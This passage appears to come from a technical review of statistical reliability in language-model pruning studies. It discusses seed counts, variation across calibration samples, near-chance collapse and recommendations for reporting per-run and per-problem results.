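Three runs are also too few to estimate the variation between seeds precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For GPrune-LLM's measured standard deviation of 0.79 points, the interval is about 0.4 to 5 points.

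| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | 95% interval for the mean, in measured standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | ±9.0 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ±2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ±1.2 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ±0.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | ±0.4 |

Going from three runs to five halves the confidence interval for the mean, and no later pair of runs narrows it as much.

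### New samples of the same calibration text

Calibrating on web text instead of arithmetic problems can change a pruned model's GSM8K score by tens of points. Drawing new passages from the same source should matter less. Liu and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.98 between neuron rankings from different samples of the same text, compared with 0.62 when they switched between Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Even with a correlation of 0.98, neurons near the cut-off can trade places, which changes the pruned model.

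The largest study of how changing the calibration samples affects accuracy is an early paper, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023). Williams and Aletras drew ten calibration sets from each of five text sources and compressed nine models in four ways. Two of the four were pruning methods that set exactly two of every four neighboring weights to zero. This leaves the matrices the same size, so the results may not carry over to structured pruning.

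LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored between 52.7% and 61.7% on RTE and between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ, depending on which of ten samples of web text was used for calibration. The average over all the tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

The two ranges probably have different causes. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so the standard deviations here are roughly 3 points on RTE and 2 on BoolQ. If a new calibration sample changed each answer independently, the standard deviation could be no larger than the binomial standard error, which is 3 points for RTE's 277 questions and 0.8 for BoolQ's 3,270. Independent changes could therefore explain the whole RTE range, but the calibration sample must have shifted many BoolQ answers together, perhaps by making the model answer "yes"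 more often.

Perplexity did not show this variation. Across ten samples of news text, Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, had a mean perplexity of 12.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while its BoolQ accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

SparseGPT's results were also worse and more variable with a smaller calibration sample. When it pruned LLaMA-7B using a single passage of web text, perplexity was 55 with a standard deviation of 11. With 128 passages, perplexity was 11.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ma and colleagues used ten short passages for structured pruning and Salim and colleagues used 32 examples, so their results may depend more on which examples were drawn than those of studies with larger samples.

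Results varied much less in a more recent measurement. In *OPTIMA*, Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B by unstructured pruning, using five samples of 128 web passages, and adjusted the remaining weights to compensate.

| Weights removed by Wanda | Average of six multiple-choice tasks | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| no adjustment | 39.96 | 0.05 |
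| adjusted by OPTIMA | 41.35 | 0.18 |

The gain of 1.39 points is far larger than either standard deviation. The standard deviation of 0.18 doesn't fit the rest of the table, because the standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average of the separate standard deviations, which is about 0.13 here. The correct value would be smaller, which would strengthen the result.

Small numerical choices can affect results more than the calibration sample does. Mozaffari and colleagues made the program that calculates the new weights 10 or 100 times more precise, which sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the six-task average, by up to 0.6 points. A study that varies only the seed would not measure this variation, although the precision setting is nearly as arbitrary.

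Neither study tests arithmetic or code. Scores on those tasks could vary much more between calibration samples, because one wrong token can make an answer wrong. The standard deviation of a multiple-choice average is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on GSM8K.

### Why collapsed models look stable

The spread between runs often shrinks when a model collapses, but this doesn't make the result more reliable. Suppose runs differ in underlying ability, measured by the log-odds of a correct answer, with a standard deviation of $\delta$. Near a success rate of $p$, their scores have a standard deviation of roughly $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.3$, that is 7.5 percentage points for a model that solves half the problems but only 0.6 for one that solves 2%.

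In Salim and colleagues' experiments, models pruned by half with book text as calibration scored between about 1.5% and 3% on GSM8K, whatever the recovery text and the order of the two stages. None of the recovery texts restored arithmetic, but scores this close to zero have little room to differ, so their similarity doesn't show that the choice of recovery text is unimportant.

The standard error formula fails when a model scores zero. A model that solves none of HumanEval's 164 problems has a calculated standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 1.8% would score zero about 5% of the time. An upper limit of roughly $3/n$ for $n$ problems is more informative than "0 ± 0".

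Multiple-choice scores near chance can also look stable, for example if the model nearly always prefers the same kind of option. The unadjusted model in the OPTIMA table scored 26.4% on MMLU, 23.7% on ARC-Challenge and 18.0% on OpenBookQA, where guessing would score about 25%. Its scores may have varied so little partly because the model had little ability left. When Mozaffari and colleagues applied a regular pruning pattern to the attention layers too, every method fell to near-chance accuracy. They left those results out because a benchmark at chance level "orders methods by noise rather than merit".

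A collapsed model's score can also jump without any gain in ability. On BoolQ, switching from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" would raise a seven-task average by 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues report that the average for a half-pruned Vicuna 7B rose from 43.9 with FLAP alone to 48.4 with their method. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from BoolQ, where the score rose from 38.5 to 58.9. The model may have started to use the passages again, but a shift toward answering "yes" could produce much the same gain.

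### Runs that recover and runs that fail

A mean and a standard deviation describe runs well when most of them lie near the mean, which may not be true of recovery training. If three of five runs bring a pruned model back to 60% on GSM8K and the other two stay at 2%, the mean is 37% with a standard deviation of 32, although no run scored near 37%. Someone who plans to train a single model needs to know that two of the five runs failed.

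There are two reasons to expect such splits. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, models trained on addition with different random seeds fell into separate clusters. Also, reinforcement learning can't improve a badly pruned model until the model solves a problem by chance, so luck early in training could determine whether a run improves at all.

Small changes in the amount of training can also determine whether fine-tuning repairs a pruned model. Mozaffari and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned 1B model on the 128 calibration passages. Its perplexity was 23 after 32 steps and 480 after 64. If the step at which training fails varies slightly between seeds, a 48-step run might succeed with one seed and fail with another.

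Three runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If one run in five fails, all three will succeed 51% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Averaging results across calibration samples can make an abrupt collapse look gradual. If a model's arithmetic collapses at pruning ratios of 15%, 20% and 25% with three different samples, the average curve falls in three moderate steps, which suggests a gradual decline that didn't happen in any of the pruned models. A single run shows a sharp threshold, but that threshold might move by five percentage points with another sample. The thresholds in single-run pruning sweeps are therefore approximate, even where the overall decline is far too large to be noise.

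### What makes a claim checkable

Publishing the result for every test problem is the most useful step and takes almost no effort. Readers can then count the problems gained and lost, correct for chance and calculate their own error estimates. If the generated answers are published too, readers can see whether a score of zero came from wrong arithmetic, endless repetition or a grading program that failed to find the answer.

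Williams and Aletras recommend releasing the calibration passages themselves. A seed and a script aren't enough, because the same seed can draw different passages on another computer or with a newer version of the software.

A paper that reports several runs should give each run's score and state exactly what changed between runs. Three individual scores take up hardly more space than a mean and a standard deviation, and readers can use them to see splits and outliers and to tell which formula was used for the standard deviation. Researchers who plan a paired comparison should say so in advance and make sure that both methods receive the same calibration passages.

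When the number of runs is limited, it is usually best to repeat the whole procedure in each run. Suppose the calibration sample contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and the training seed contributes 1. Pruning once and fine-tuning the result six times gives an average with a standard error of $\sqrt{4 + 1/6} \approx 2.0$ points, because all six models use the same calibration sample. Pruning six times with new samples and fine-tuning each model once reduces it to $\sqrt{5/6} \approx 0.9$. The second plan takes little more computing time than the first, since scoring the units is usually much faster than fine-tuning.
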